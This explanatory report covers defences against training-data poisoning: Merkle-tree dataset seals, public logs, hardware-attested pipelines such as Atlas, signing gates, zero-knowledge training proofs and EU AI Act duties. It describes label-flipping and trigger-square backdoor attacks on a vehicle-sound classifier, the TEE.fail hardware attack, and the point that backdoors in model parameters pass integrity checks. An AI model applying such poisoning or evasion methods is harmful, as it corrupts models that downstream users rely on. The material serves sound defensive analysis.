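Ai2 publishes its training data, but readers still can't confirm that the released files match what Olmo 3 trained on. A dataset's owner can at least commit to its exact contents on a known date by sealing it, which means computing one hash that covers every record, signing that hash and publishing it. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) first poisoned a set of traffic recordings and then built a seal to protect it.

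### False labels on trucks

The recordings come from Melbourne. *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024) describes 20 collection points and six types of vehicle. Dahme's reference list mistakenly credits the dataset to other people. Dahme used about 9,600 clips that each contain a single vehicle. About 84% are cars, and only about 260, or 2.7%, are trucks. Software turned each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's pitches change over time, and a small image classifier learned to identify the type of vehicle.

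The attacker in this study can write to the label files or another unprotected part of the pipeline, and wants the classifier to mistake trucks for cars. In the simpler of two attacks, Dahme changed some truck labels to "car" and left the recordings alone, training three models at each level of poisoning:

| Truck labels changed | Share of all clips | Test trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
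|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 1% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 2% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this attack because trucks are so rare. If they make up 2.7% of the test clips, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, as long as the attack doesn't affect other vehicles. A classifier that labeled every clip a car would still score about 84%. The 0.5% figure also understates the attack, since 48 labels are about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set.

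The results aren't quite consistent, though. A classifier that went from recognising trucks to missing 96% of them should have lost about 2.6 points of accuracy, but with 48 false labels its accuracy didn't fall. Quadrupling the number of false labels also didn't change the share of trucks it missed. The unpoisoned classifier may already have been bad at recognising trucks, in which case the attack had less effect than it appears to from the table. Dahme doesn't report how many trucks the unpoisoned classifier recognised. The 192 false labels in the last row are also odd, because the training set has fewer than 192 trucks.

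The other attack was a backdoor. Dahme changed 0.5% of the labels as before and also stamped a 12-pixel-wide white square in the corner of each affected spectrogram. The poisoned classifier labelled 94.87% of test trucks as cars, with or without the square, so the trigger made no difference. (That percentage is 37 out of 39, so the test probably used only 39 trucks.) Dahme thinks too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the model to learn what a truck sounds like. But about 134 remained, and a classifier that was poor at recognising trucks even without poisoning would have produced the same result.

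A developer who checked accuracy separately for each vehicle type would have noticed either attack, because even the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary trucks. Dahme lists this check as useless against backdoors, which is true of a backdoor that doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary trucks.

### From four records to one root

Dahme's seal works as follows:

1. Software hashes each clip's audio file and its spectrogram file.
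2. It joins the clip's identifier, its label and those two hashes, and hashes the result. This gives one hash per record.
3. It hashes the record hashes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
4. The owner signs the root.
5. Before loading any data, the trainer recomputes the root from the files, compares it with the signed one, and stops if they differ.

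With four clips, the tree looks like this:

```
               root
             /      \
          H12        H34
         /   \      /   \
       H1     H2  H3     H4
       |      |   |      |
      car  truck tram   car
```

Suppose an attacker changes the label of clip 2 from "truck" to "car". The table follows the change upwards, with invented two-character codes in place of real 64-character hashes:

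| Hash | Made from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | clip 1 | 3f | 3f |
| H2 | clip 2 | a8 | **51** |
| H3 | clip 3 | c2 | c2 |
| H4 | clip 4 | 07 | 07 |
| H12 | H1 and H2 | 9b | **e4** |
| H34 | H3 and H4 | 6d | 6d |
| Root | H12 and H34 | 1c | **b7** |

Dahme tested the defence by giving the program a poisoned label list, and the program reported a mismatch and stopped. The paper describes no other test of the seal and gives no timings. Any changed label changes the root, so a mismatch was almost certain, and the test mainly confirms that the code works.

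A single hash of the whole label file would have been enough to catch a changed label, without a Merkle tree. Ali and Cassioli (2026), who built a similar seal in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, accept that a signed list of separate hashes would locate most changes equally well.

A tree is more useful for proving that one record belongs to a large dataset. To prove it for clip 2, the owner hands over the record and two hashes, H1 and H34. The checker hashes the record to get H2, combines it with H1 to get H12, combines that with H34, and compares the result with the signed root. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so a million records need

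log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9,

or 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. The checker never has to see the other 999,999 records.

### Publishing the root before training

The trainer needs a copy of the root that an attacker can't replace. A public append-only log can provide one. People can add entries to it, but readers can detect whether anyone has changed or removed an old entry.

The best-known logs of this kind list the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling point out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could record any kind of data. Such a log is a Merkle tree. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. To prove that the first four are unchanged, the operator supplies a single hash that covers the three new ones. The reader combines this hash with the saved root, and the result should match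 the current root.

A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different readers. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as something its users have to trust. Readers can reduce the risk by comparing the roots they receive. Ali and Cassioli instead put their roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. This avoids relying on one operator, but they have to pay a fee for each entry.

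A newspaper can do the same job. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested printing roots in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep copies. Surety's *Our Technology* describes a commercial service that prints a summary hash in The New York Times every week.

Publishing the root proves that the data existed by the publication date, because nobody can feasibly construct data to fit a hash that is already in print. The date matters most if something goes wrong. Suppose the truck classifier fails in use, and its owner quietly corrects the 48 labels, seals the corrected files and presents them as the training data. If the owner had to publish the root before training, anyone could see that these are not the files sealed then. The owner can publish the root without publishing the recordings.

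In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that one organisation carries out for another, the model's owner publishes the training rules and the roots of the dataset and the starting model before training begins. Checkers can then work out which examples belong in each step and repeat parts of the training.

Without such a check, a published root doesn't prove that anyone trained on the data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Merkle trees to help price training documents, acknowledges that its records show only that they haven't been altered, not that the training was done correctly. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer finishes each pass through the data by publishing a root covering saved copies of the model. A checker then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training. Because these are chosen after the root is published, the trainer can't do honest work on those stretches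 alone.

### A label changed after sealing

If an intruder relabels one truck after the owner publishes the root hash, checking the dataset against the seal reveals the change, however small. The same check would reveal a white square added to a spectrogram.

The owner can find the altered record by comparing every record's hash with the one from an intact copy. Ali and Cassioli's prototype hashes every cell of a table separately and found the exact altered cell in every trial. But when they inserted a row into a table of 20, it flagged 12 to 16 rows in each column, because each hash included a row number and the later rows had all moved. Dahme's record hashes use the clip's identifier instead of a row number, so software that matches records by identifier would flag only the inserted record.

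The check covers only what went into the hashes. Dahme's record hash doesn't include whether a clip belongs to the training set or the test set, so an intruder could move correctly labelled clips of trucks out of the training set without changing the root. Dahme recommends signing the output of every stage, which would protect the file that lists the split. The checking program also needs protection.

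Afterwards, investigators have an intact copy and an altered copy, and they know the period in which the data must have changed. They still need an access log to find out who changed it.

### A label changed before sealing

If the attacker relabels 48 trucks before the owner computes the root, the seal will not reveal any of the changes, just as a signature on the email file would not reveal a label that was already wrong. This is a serious gap in Dahme's design, which computes the root only after software has produced the spectrograms. By then, a dishonest labelling company, one of the attackers Dahme considers, will already have mislabelled the data.

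Sealing each batch of labels as soon as it arrives would leave less time for tampering, but it can't help if the labeller lied. Somebody has to check the content, which is quite feasible in this dataset. If trucks and cars are divided between training and testing in the same proportion, about 5,700 training clips are labelled "car", including the 48 mislabelled trucks. Someone who listens to 350 of these clips at random has about a 95% chance of hearing at least one of those trucks, assuming they can tell a truck from a car by ear.

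The seal does preserve evidence for that check. The label was already "car" on the sealing date, so investigators can rule out everyone who gained access later. The seal also covers the audio, so the owner can't swap the recording to make the label look right. Akgül and colleagues also include each example's source, licence and preprocessing fingerprint in the record hash. Investigators could then sort the bad labels by source, if whoever entered the source told the truth.

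### A label changed by the key holder

Whoever holds the signing key can change a label, compute a new root and sign it, and the signature will be valid. Ali and Cassioli assume that the owner's key is safe and leave dishonest owners to future work.

A public log makes this change visible if the original root is already in it. The key holder can't remove that entry, so the new root either appears as a second entry or doesn't appear at all. The trainer should refuse any root missing from the log. A trainer who automatically takes the latest entry will train on the altered data, so the trainer should accept a replacement only with a list of the changed records and, ideally, a second person's signature.

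Two signed roots and a copy of each version are unusually good evidence in this case. They show exactly which labels changed, and the key holder can plausibly deny the signature only by claiming that someone stole the key. A real theft would leave the same evidence, but an honest owner who watches the log would notice an entry they didn't make, much as website owners can watch for certificates they didn't request. If the key holder changed the label before publishing the first root, however, the log contains only the altered version and the change goes unnoticed.

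### Signatures that have to last

People may need to check a seal for as long as anyone uses models trained on the data. A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today. Dahme therefore chose ML-DSA, a signature method that NIST standardised in 2024 to resist such attacks.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic released a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack currently needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from practical. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have since disclosed unrelated weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they support a faster move to the NIST standards. ML-DSA is still a sensible choice, but an owner should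 plan to replace it if necessary. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the NSA's latest advice treats being able to replace a method as at least as important as the method's strength.

A dated public record also protects old signatures. Bayer and colleagues showed that a signature stays credible after someone breaks the signing method, if there is proof that it existed before the break. If the owner publishes the signature and the root in a public log in 2026, a forger in 2040 may be able to produce a valid-looking signature on poisoned data, but that signature will have no log entry from 2026.

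### Data that changes every day

Suppose the dataset grows to a million clips, and staff correct 10,000 labels a day. Updating the tree for one record takes 21 hashes, so a day's corrections need at most 210,000, compared with about two million to rebuild the whole tree. An ordinary computer can do either in seconds. The trainer's full check takes longer because it has to read every audio file. If the files total one terabyte and the disk reads 500 megabytes a second, reading them takes about 33 minutes.

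Storage and staff time cost more. Each correction changes the root, so every version needs a new signature and log entry. The owner also has to keep the old versions, or enough information to rebuild them. Even converting the audio to a smaller format would change every record hash, just as resizing a web image makes it fail a strict check.

Someone also has to decide whether to sign each version. Reviewing 10,000 corrections at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours, which is more than three people can do in a working day. A program could sign automatically every night, but it would also sign whatever an intruder had changed that day. It is more practical to collect the corrections in a separate batch, review a sample, and release a new sealed version once a week. The trainer then always works from a fixed version, though legitimate corrections may take several days to reach the trainer.

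If someone asks the owner to delete a recording, the owner can erase the clip and its label but keep the 32-byte record hash. Anyone can still recompute the old root and check the remaining clips, but nobody can check whether the deleted clip's label was false.

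## Signed records for every step of a training pipeline

Dahme's seal covers one version of a dataset. Before a model trains on that data, several programs usually clean, convert and combine it, often on another company's computers. Each program writes new files that the seal doesn't cover. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel's research division that makes a signed record of every step from raw data to deployed model.

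Atlas is designed for cases where the people involved don't fully trust each other. A cloud provider might skip an expensive step to save money, or a dishonest employee there might poison the data. A website that distributes datasets might hand out a different file from the one its author uploaded.

### How Atlas records a step

In Atlas, a small program runs beside the training pipeline and hashes every file that enters or leaves a step. When the step ends, it writes an attestation, a signed statement of what went in, what was done and what came out. For a training step, the attestation includes the settings and the changes to the model's parameters. Atlas stores attestations in the same format as the content credentials that people attach to photographs.

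Each attestation also contains the hashes of the attestations for its input files, so anyone who has the attestation for a finished model can trace the model back to the raw data. If someone rewrites an old attestation, its hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the next attestation.

A signature by itself shows only who made a statement. A provider could skip the cleaning and still sign a statement that it had cleaned the data. To prevent this, Atlas runs each step in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and its administrators. The processor hashes the software loaded into this area and signs a report of the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. If a provider loads a different cleaning program, the hash changes. The key that signs the attestation also comes from the protected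 area, so an administrator who wants to forge an attestation doesn't have the key.

The attestations go into an append-only log like the ones that list website certificates. The log also holds "golden values", the hashes of files and software that people have accepted as good.

Finally, a verifier compares all this with expectations stated in advance. Before a file enters a step, the verifier checks that the right parties signed its attestation and that its hash matches the accepted one. It then checks the hardware reports to see whether the expected software ran, and follows the chain back as far as the policy requires.

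### One file, from collection to fine-tuned model

Suppose a company collects 10,000 customer emails and hires a cloud provider to remove duplicates, set some emails aside for testing, and fine-tune a language model on the rest. The company states that it expects these steps in this order and names the version of the software for each. The table shows the chain if everything goes to plan, with invented two-character codes in place of real hashes:

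| Step | Files in | Files out | Hash of the attestation | Earlier attestations it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | none | raw emails (3f) | 11 | none |
| Remove duplicates | 3f | cleaned emails (a8) | 27 | 11 |
| Split | a8 | training set (c2), test set (9d) | 5e | 27 |
| Fine-tune | c2 and the base model (60) | finished model (e4) | 83 | 5e and 4b |

The hash 4b belongs to an attestation that the base model's developer made earlier, so the chain continues into another company's work.

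If someone at the provider edits the training set after the split, its hash will no longer match c2, and the verifier will reject the file before fine-tuning begins.

If the provider skips the second step and splits the raw emails, the attestation for the split will list 3f as its input and include 11 instead of 27. The verifier will then find no attestation for removing duplicates. The provider can't forge one, because only the approved program in the protected area can sign it.

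Reordering the steps is subtler. If the provider splits the emails before removing duplicates from each part, copies of the same email may remain in both parts, and the model will do misleadingly well on the test. An attestation can include the hash of another only if the other already exists, so the links in the chain show the order in which the steps happened. However, the verifier will reject the chain only if the company's policy specifies the order of the steps as well as which steps are required.

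Like Dahme's seal, the chain can't reveal poison that was already in the raw file. It also can't reveal a fault in the approved software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's protected hardware, states that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

### Two small trials

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, an early language model, and the other adapted a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in every test, and most of the slowdown came from writing the records.

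Atlas also cuts verification time by up to 50% by reusing results for unchanged files and checking unrelated files in parallel. That figure is relative to an earlier, unoptimised version of Atlas, so it doesn't show whether verification is fast enough for a large pipeline.

The evidence for Atlas is limited. Spoczynski and colleagues call their tests preliminary and give no training times, dataset sizes or number of runs. They also report no trial in which someone tampered with a file or skipped a step, so the case that Atlas would detect either rests on its design. That argument is good for changes made between recorded steps, because hashes and signatures are well understood.

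Intel Labs has since released part of the system as free software. In *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*, Spoczynski presents it as a way for organisations to check a model's history. The tool can sign records for datasets as well as models, and support for protected hardware is optional. But Intel Labs warns on the page for version 0.3.0, *Atlas CLI*, that the code is unstable and "not intended for use in production environments".

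### What users of Atlas have to trust

Atlas works only if the log's operator, the verifier and the protected hardware are all trustworthy. A dishonest operator, for example, could list the hash of a poisoned file among the accepted values.

Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the log lets verifiers detect data that a producer used but didn't declare. This holds for steps that run inside Atlas, but a producer could mix poisoned documents into a file on an ordinary computer and then register the result as raw data. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), which describes a similar system that tracks individual examples, is more explicit about this problem. It states that its system can't handle operators who deliberately bypass the logging before records are committed, and suggests protected hardware as part of the answer.

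The hardware also has weaknesses. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. Some of these keys sign hardware reports, so an attacker who had one could produce a convincing report for software that never ran in a protected environment. The attack also undermines the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips.

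According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the root cause is that current processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so someone who watches the encrypted traffic can recognise repeated values. Only a hardware change can fix this. *TEE Anchor* also notes that the attacker has to install a device in the machine, which is much harder in a guarded data centre.

Security guards can keep outsiders away from the machines, but they offer less protection against the cloud provider, which employs them and which Atlas's threat model includes as a possible attacker. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats they address. Atlas therefore offers good protection against a provider's employee who works remotely, but much less against a provider willing to physically tamper with its own machines.

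### Extending the records to AI chips

Most large models train on AI chips rather than on a computer's main processor. Atlas protects data moving between the two, but its hardware reports don't cover the work on the AI chip. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by combining an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip that can sign reports about its own configuration.

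They also closed a gap in how Atlas hashes data. Large datasets often stay on disk during training, and the training program reads examples from them in random order. Atlas hashes the whole file once, so someone who controls the disk could change an example after the hash and before the program reads it.

The remedy is to hash each example at the moment the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every random order, so the researchers multiply the hashes together instead:

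H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n).

Here dᵢ is example number i, and h turns the example and its number into one large number. To keep H at a fixed size, the software divides by a large prime after each multiplication and keeps only the remainder. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. Including the example's number lets a verifier detect an attacker who supplies example 9 when the program asks for example 4.

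The cost depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Time without records | Time with records | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4% |
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes | 5.9% |
| Preparing a sample of book text for training | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |

Hashing takes about 2.5 milliseconds per example whatever the task. This adds less than 1% to the time needed to train Llama, which took 311 milliseconds per example, but about 60% to data preparation that takes only 4 milliseconds per example. (Chantasantitam and colleagues give the second increase as 38% because they divide by the total time, including hashing.) Developers prepare a dataset once and may use it for many models, so even a 60% increase may be acceptable. At this rate, hashing 260 million documents would take about a week on one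 processor core, and a large project could split the work among many cores.

These figures leave out the slowdown from the protected hardware, which was switched on in both columns. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that slowdown on a newer machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. With protection on, training took about 10–13% longer, or 24% longer when it used a faster, less precise number format. Almost all of the delay came from encrypting the traffic between chips. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but they published detailed results for each configuration, including the unflattering ones.

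The tests covered a single machine. With protection on, chips in one machine can't send data directly to chips in another, so the data has to take a slower route through the main processors. Ai2 used 1,024 chips, or 128 such machines, for the larger Olmo 3 model, and nobody has shown that protected hardware is practical for a run of that size. A planned standard for connecting devices securely could make the slower route unnecessary, but the machine in these tests didn't support it. For now, hardware-backed records look realistic for fine-tuning on one machine but unproven for pretraining.

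Hardware reports also miss attacks that happen after a program starts. They describe the software as it was loaded, so an attacker who exploits a bug while it runs can alter its results without changing the report. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks nearly every attempt a program makes to write to memory, and records whether anything other than the requested operation modified the output. It made a simple decision-tree model 7% slower on average and a small neural network 113% slower. The monitor was built for models that answer requests, and would need further work before it could be used for training.

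### A gate that allows, quarantines or blocks

Signed records protect a company only if someone checks them before using the file. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate for this purpose. Every model, dataset or software package from outside has to pass it before it can enter the company's training or production systems. The gate asks for claims about how the producer made the file and about how others can safely use it:

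| Claims about training | Claims about release |
|---|---|
| Which data, in which version, and how the training run sampled it | Name, version and hash |
| Training code and configuration | File format, excluding formats that can run code when opened |
| Versions of the supporting software | Whether the files include programs |
| Settings such as the learning rate and random seed | Results of malware scans |
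| Type of chip and its software | Results of basic tests |
| Start and end times, and hashes of the log and output | Permissions needed, such as internet access |

The producer signs the training claims and ties them to the hash of the exact file, so nobody can attach them to a different model. The release claims go into a bill of materials in the standard CycloneDX format, accompanied by signatures and scan reports. The signature is an improvement on a plain bill of materials, which anyone who passes the model on could edit, but it doesn't make the contents true.

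In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, advises users to decide whose claims they are willing to believe before they check the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, they can trust that signer less in future. This works well for large suppliers with a reputation to lose, but it does little against someone who creates a new identity for each attack.

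After checking the claims, the gate allows the file if the evidence satisfies the company's policy, quarantines it if the evidence is insufficient, and blocks it if the risk is too high. It records the reasons for each decision.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with an unsigned model that a team downloads from a public website for fine-tuning. The model's file format can run hidden code when opened. The gate scans the files without opening them, quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team can then ask the producer for a signature or convert the model to a safer format. If the company has suitable tools, it can also open the model on an isolated machine. If the model's files start unexpected programs or try to contact the internet, the gate blocks the model.

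The gate is a design, and Tan and colleagues report no experimental results. They plan to test it against a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They plan to measure the share of steps in each attack that trigger at least one rule. They also plan to count the harmless files that the gate wrongly flags, which is just as important because a gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on the first measure.

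That count could be high. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% declared a training dataset, signed or unsigned. Erfan and colleagues found 39% in a much smaller set. The 7.1% figure includes many models that hardly anyone uses, since fewer than 8% had received a "like". Still, a company that insisted on full training claims would have to quarantine most public models, and its staff would face a long queue of exceptions.

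Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. A model that learned from 250 poisoned documents could have a valid signature, a safe format and a clean malware scan, because the backdoor is in its parameters and not in any program a scanner could recognise. Detecting the backdoor may require extra tests designed for the model's task.

### Proving which data a model used without showing it

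Both Atlas and the gate require trust in a chipmaker or a producer. A zero-knowledge proof reduces the need for that trust by letting a developer prove mathematically that a calculation followed agreed rules, without revealing the data it used. For example, a hospital could prove that it fine-tuned a model only on records its ethics committee had approved, without showing anyone the records.

Akgül and colleagues designed a system of this kind for fine-tuning a language model with LoRA, the method that trains a small add-on. It works in four stages:

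1. The developer publishes a hash that commits them to the approved dataset, along with the training rules and the starting model.
2. For each training step, software proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the new parameters follow from the old ones under the published rules.
3. The software combines the proofs of all the steps into a single proof for the whole run.
4. Anyone can check that proof against the published hash and the finished model.

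The proof can also cover limits on the data, such as a rule that no supplier may provide more than 20% of the examples. Outsiders could then confirm, without seeing the data, that the developer kept to the limit.

The final proof is 4–6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Creating it takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, so a short run of 1,000 steps would need 4.7 to 8.7 hours on top of the training itself. The system also has to replace some of the model's arithmetic with simpler approximations that are easier to prove. These raised the model's perplexity by 2–3%, a small loss of quality.

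Proofs that cover a whole model are much slower. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite earlier work in which proving the training of logistic regression, a very simple classifier, took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself. In *PAL*M*, they report that verifying one training iteration of VGG11, an older image classifier, takes about 15 minutes. Pretraining a large language model takes a vast number of much bigger steps, so proofs of pretraining are not feasible for now.

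Where proofs are practical, they have a clear advantage over protected hardware because a device attached to the memory wires can't forge them. Protected hardware adds far less overhead, however. Akgül and colleagues suggest using both, hardware to control access to private data and proofs to confirm the calculations.

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the data secret, so outsiders can't search it for poison themselves, as they can with Dolma 3. They have to rely on whoever inspected the data before the developer committed to it.

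### Who signs models and datasets in 2026

Some large companies now sign their finished models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, provides a free tool for this. According to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, the tool can handle models of any size and format. It hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect changes to the configuration as well as the parameters.

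NVIDIA is the most prominent user. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major model hub to offer this. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle, a website where people share models and datasets, has also adopted the method. A Kaggle prototype signs each model automatically when its author uploads it. Automatic signing will probably increase adoption more than advice would, because authors don't have to learn a new tool or look after a key.

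NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, and Kaggle's prototype signs at upload, so neither signature would reveal a change an employee made between the end of training and publication. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication. A user could then compare the two signatures.

All of these signatures cover models. The same methods would work for training data, and CoSAI expects people to extend them to datasets once the software is ready, but there is little sign that anyone routinely does this yet. Someone who downloads a model from NVIDIA's catalogue can therefore confirm that NVIDIA published those exact files, but can't use the signature to find out what data the model was trained on.

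## What European law requires and security agencies recommend

NVIDIA signs its models and Ai2 publishes its data by choice, but European law will require some records of training data for certain products. The idea goes back to voluntary guidelines that the European Commission appointed a panel of advisers, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, to write. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

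### The reasoning of the 2019 guidelines

One of the guidelines' seven requirements, on privacy and data governance, covers malicious data. PANELFIT restates the argument that feeding malicious data into an AI system may change its behaviour, particularly if the system keeps learning by itself. The guidelines therefore ask developers to test and document each step. The same should apply to systems an organisation acquires from someone else.

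The part about acquired systems is the hardest to comply with. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has usually never seen the training data, so it can only ask the seller for records. Still, the introduction to the revised checklist, AI HLEG's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), explains that the group intended it for AI that an organisation has "developed, deployed, procured or used".

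The guidelines recommend documentation and testing to guard against malicious data, but they call for access rules to protect privacy. They say organisations that handle personal data should set out who may access it and under what conditions, and admit only qualified staff who need it. Such rules often limit tampering too, since someone who can't open a file can't edit it. But a dataset of traffic sounds may contain no personal data, in which case the rules wouldn't apply, and a contractor who never sees a customer's name can still enter false ratings.

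None of this was binding. The group had no power to make law, and its checklist was a tool for self-assessment.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turned much of this into law. Its most detailed rules on training data cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are safety components of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An ordinary spam filter fits neither category, so its maker has none of the duties described here.

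According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers (the companies that put a system on the market under their own name) must manage where data comes from, how people collect it, and how they label, clean and update it. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A label falsified by an attacker is still an error, so the article covers poisoning indirectly, without mentioning it. It also sets a standard for sound data, and a hash can't show whether data meets it.

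Article 11 requires technical documentation. A provider has to prepare it before launch and keep it up to date, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 11* summarises. The contents appear on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, and several of them correspond closely to the 2019 guidelines:

- the steps of development, including any pre-trained systems or tools from other companies and how the provider changed them
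- datasheets that describe the training data, its provenance, and how the provider obtained and selected it
- labelling procedures and cleaning methods, such as a search for outliers
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- cybersecurity measures

The list doesn't include a hash of the dataset or a history of changes to it. The signatures are on test reports and don't have to be digital. A provider could therefore describe its data accurately and still be unable to prove that a file is the one it described.

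According to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, providers also need written procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing and filtering data, and a document that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. These requirements could matter more in daily work. The article doesn't explicitly require rules on who may edit labels, but a careful provider would include them.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help people monitor them in operation, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. These logs might show that a recruitment tool began rejecting unusually many applicants in March, but they wouldn't identify an employee who had changed 500 labels in its training data in January.

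The Act's explicit requirement for access controls is also narrow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, places it in a new Article 4a. Companies that use sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, to check a system for bias must strictly control and document access to that data. The purpose, as in 2019, is to protect privacy.

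### The article that names data poisoning

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. These measures must also cover "model poisoning", which is tampering with a pre-trained component that the provider builds on.

The provider must be able to detect and deal with attacks as well as keep intruders out. But the duty applies only "where appropriate", and the measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. The article doesn't specify how many labels to recheck or what share of poisoned data a filter has to catch. The provider first judges what is appropriate, and an authority may later disagree.

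It is also unclear how far the article covers insiders. Its paragraph on cybersecurity begins by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which hardly describes an employee whose job is to approve labels. The sentence on data poisoning doesn't specify the attacker, so a sensible reading would include the employee, but a company could argue otherwise. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say had received little attention.

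Under the 2026 amendment, a product that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. This avoids duplicate work, but how much it helps against poisoning depends on what the declaration covers, because a product can be well defended against hackers and still have been trained on false labels.

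### Duties for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 requires providers to document the type and origin of their training data and how they selected and filtered it. On request, they must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they are among the most powerful.

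Providers of all general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must also publish a summary of their training content. The Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Providers describe their data by type, such as public datasets, scraped websites, user data and text generated by other models. Large companies also list the top 10% of scraped web domains by the amount of content taken.

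If someone discovers poison in a well-known public dataset, the summaries should help outsiders see which models used it. They would be much less useful against planted comments, because an attacker who posted on thousands of small blogs would probably use domains outside the top 10%, and a listed domain doesn't show which pages the provider took.

Providers of the most powerful models have extra duties under Article 55. They must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't mention data poisoning, but a backdoor could well be a risk providers must assess.

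A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. The security commitments mainly address model theft and unauthorised access. According to the European Union's 2026 amendment, providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but signing it doesn't create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a company meets the law unless someone shows otherwise.

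A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model will therefore have to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoning of that model, even though only the model's developer can examine the pretraining data. The developer has no duty that mentions poisoning by name.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates, and Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* the one for older general-purpose models:

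| Covered by the rules | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Duties apply now, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

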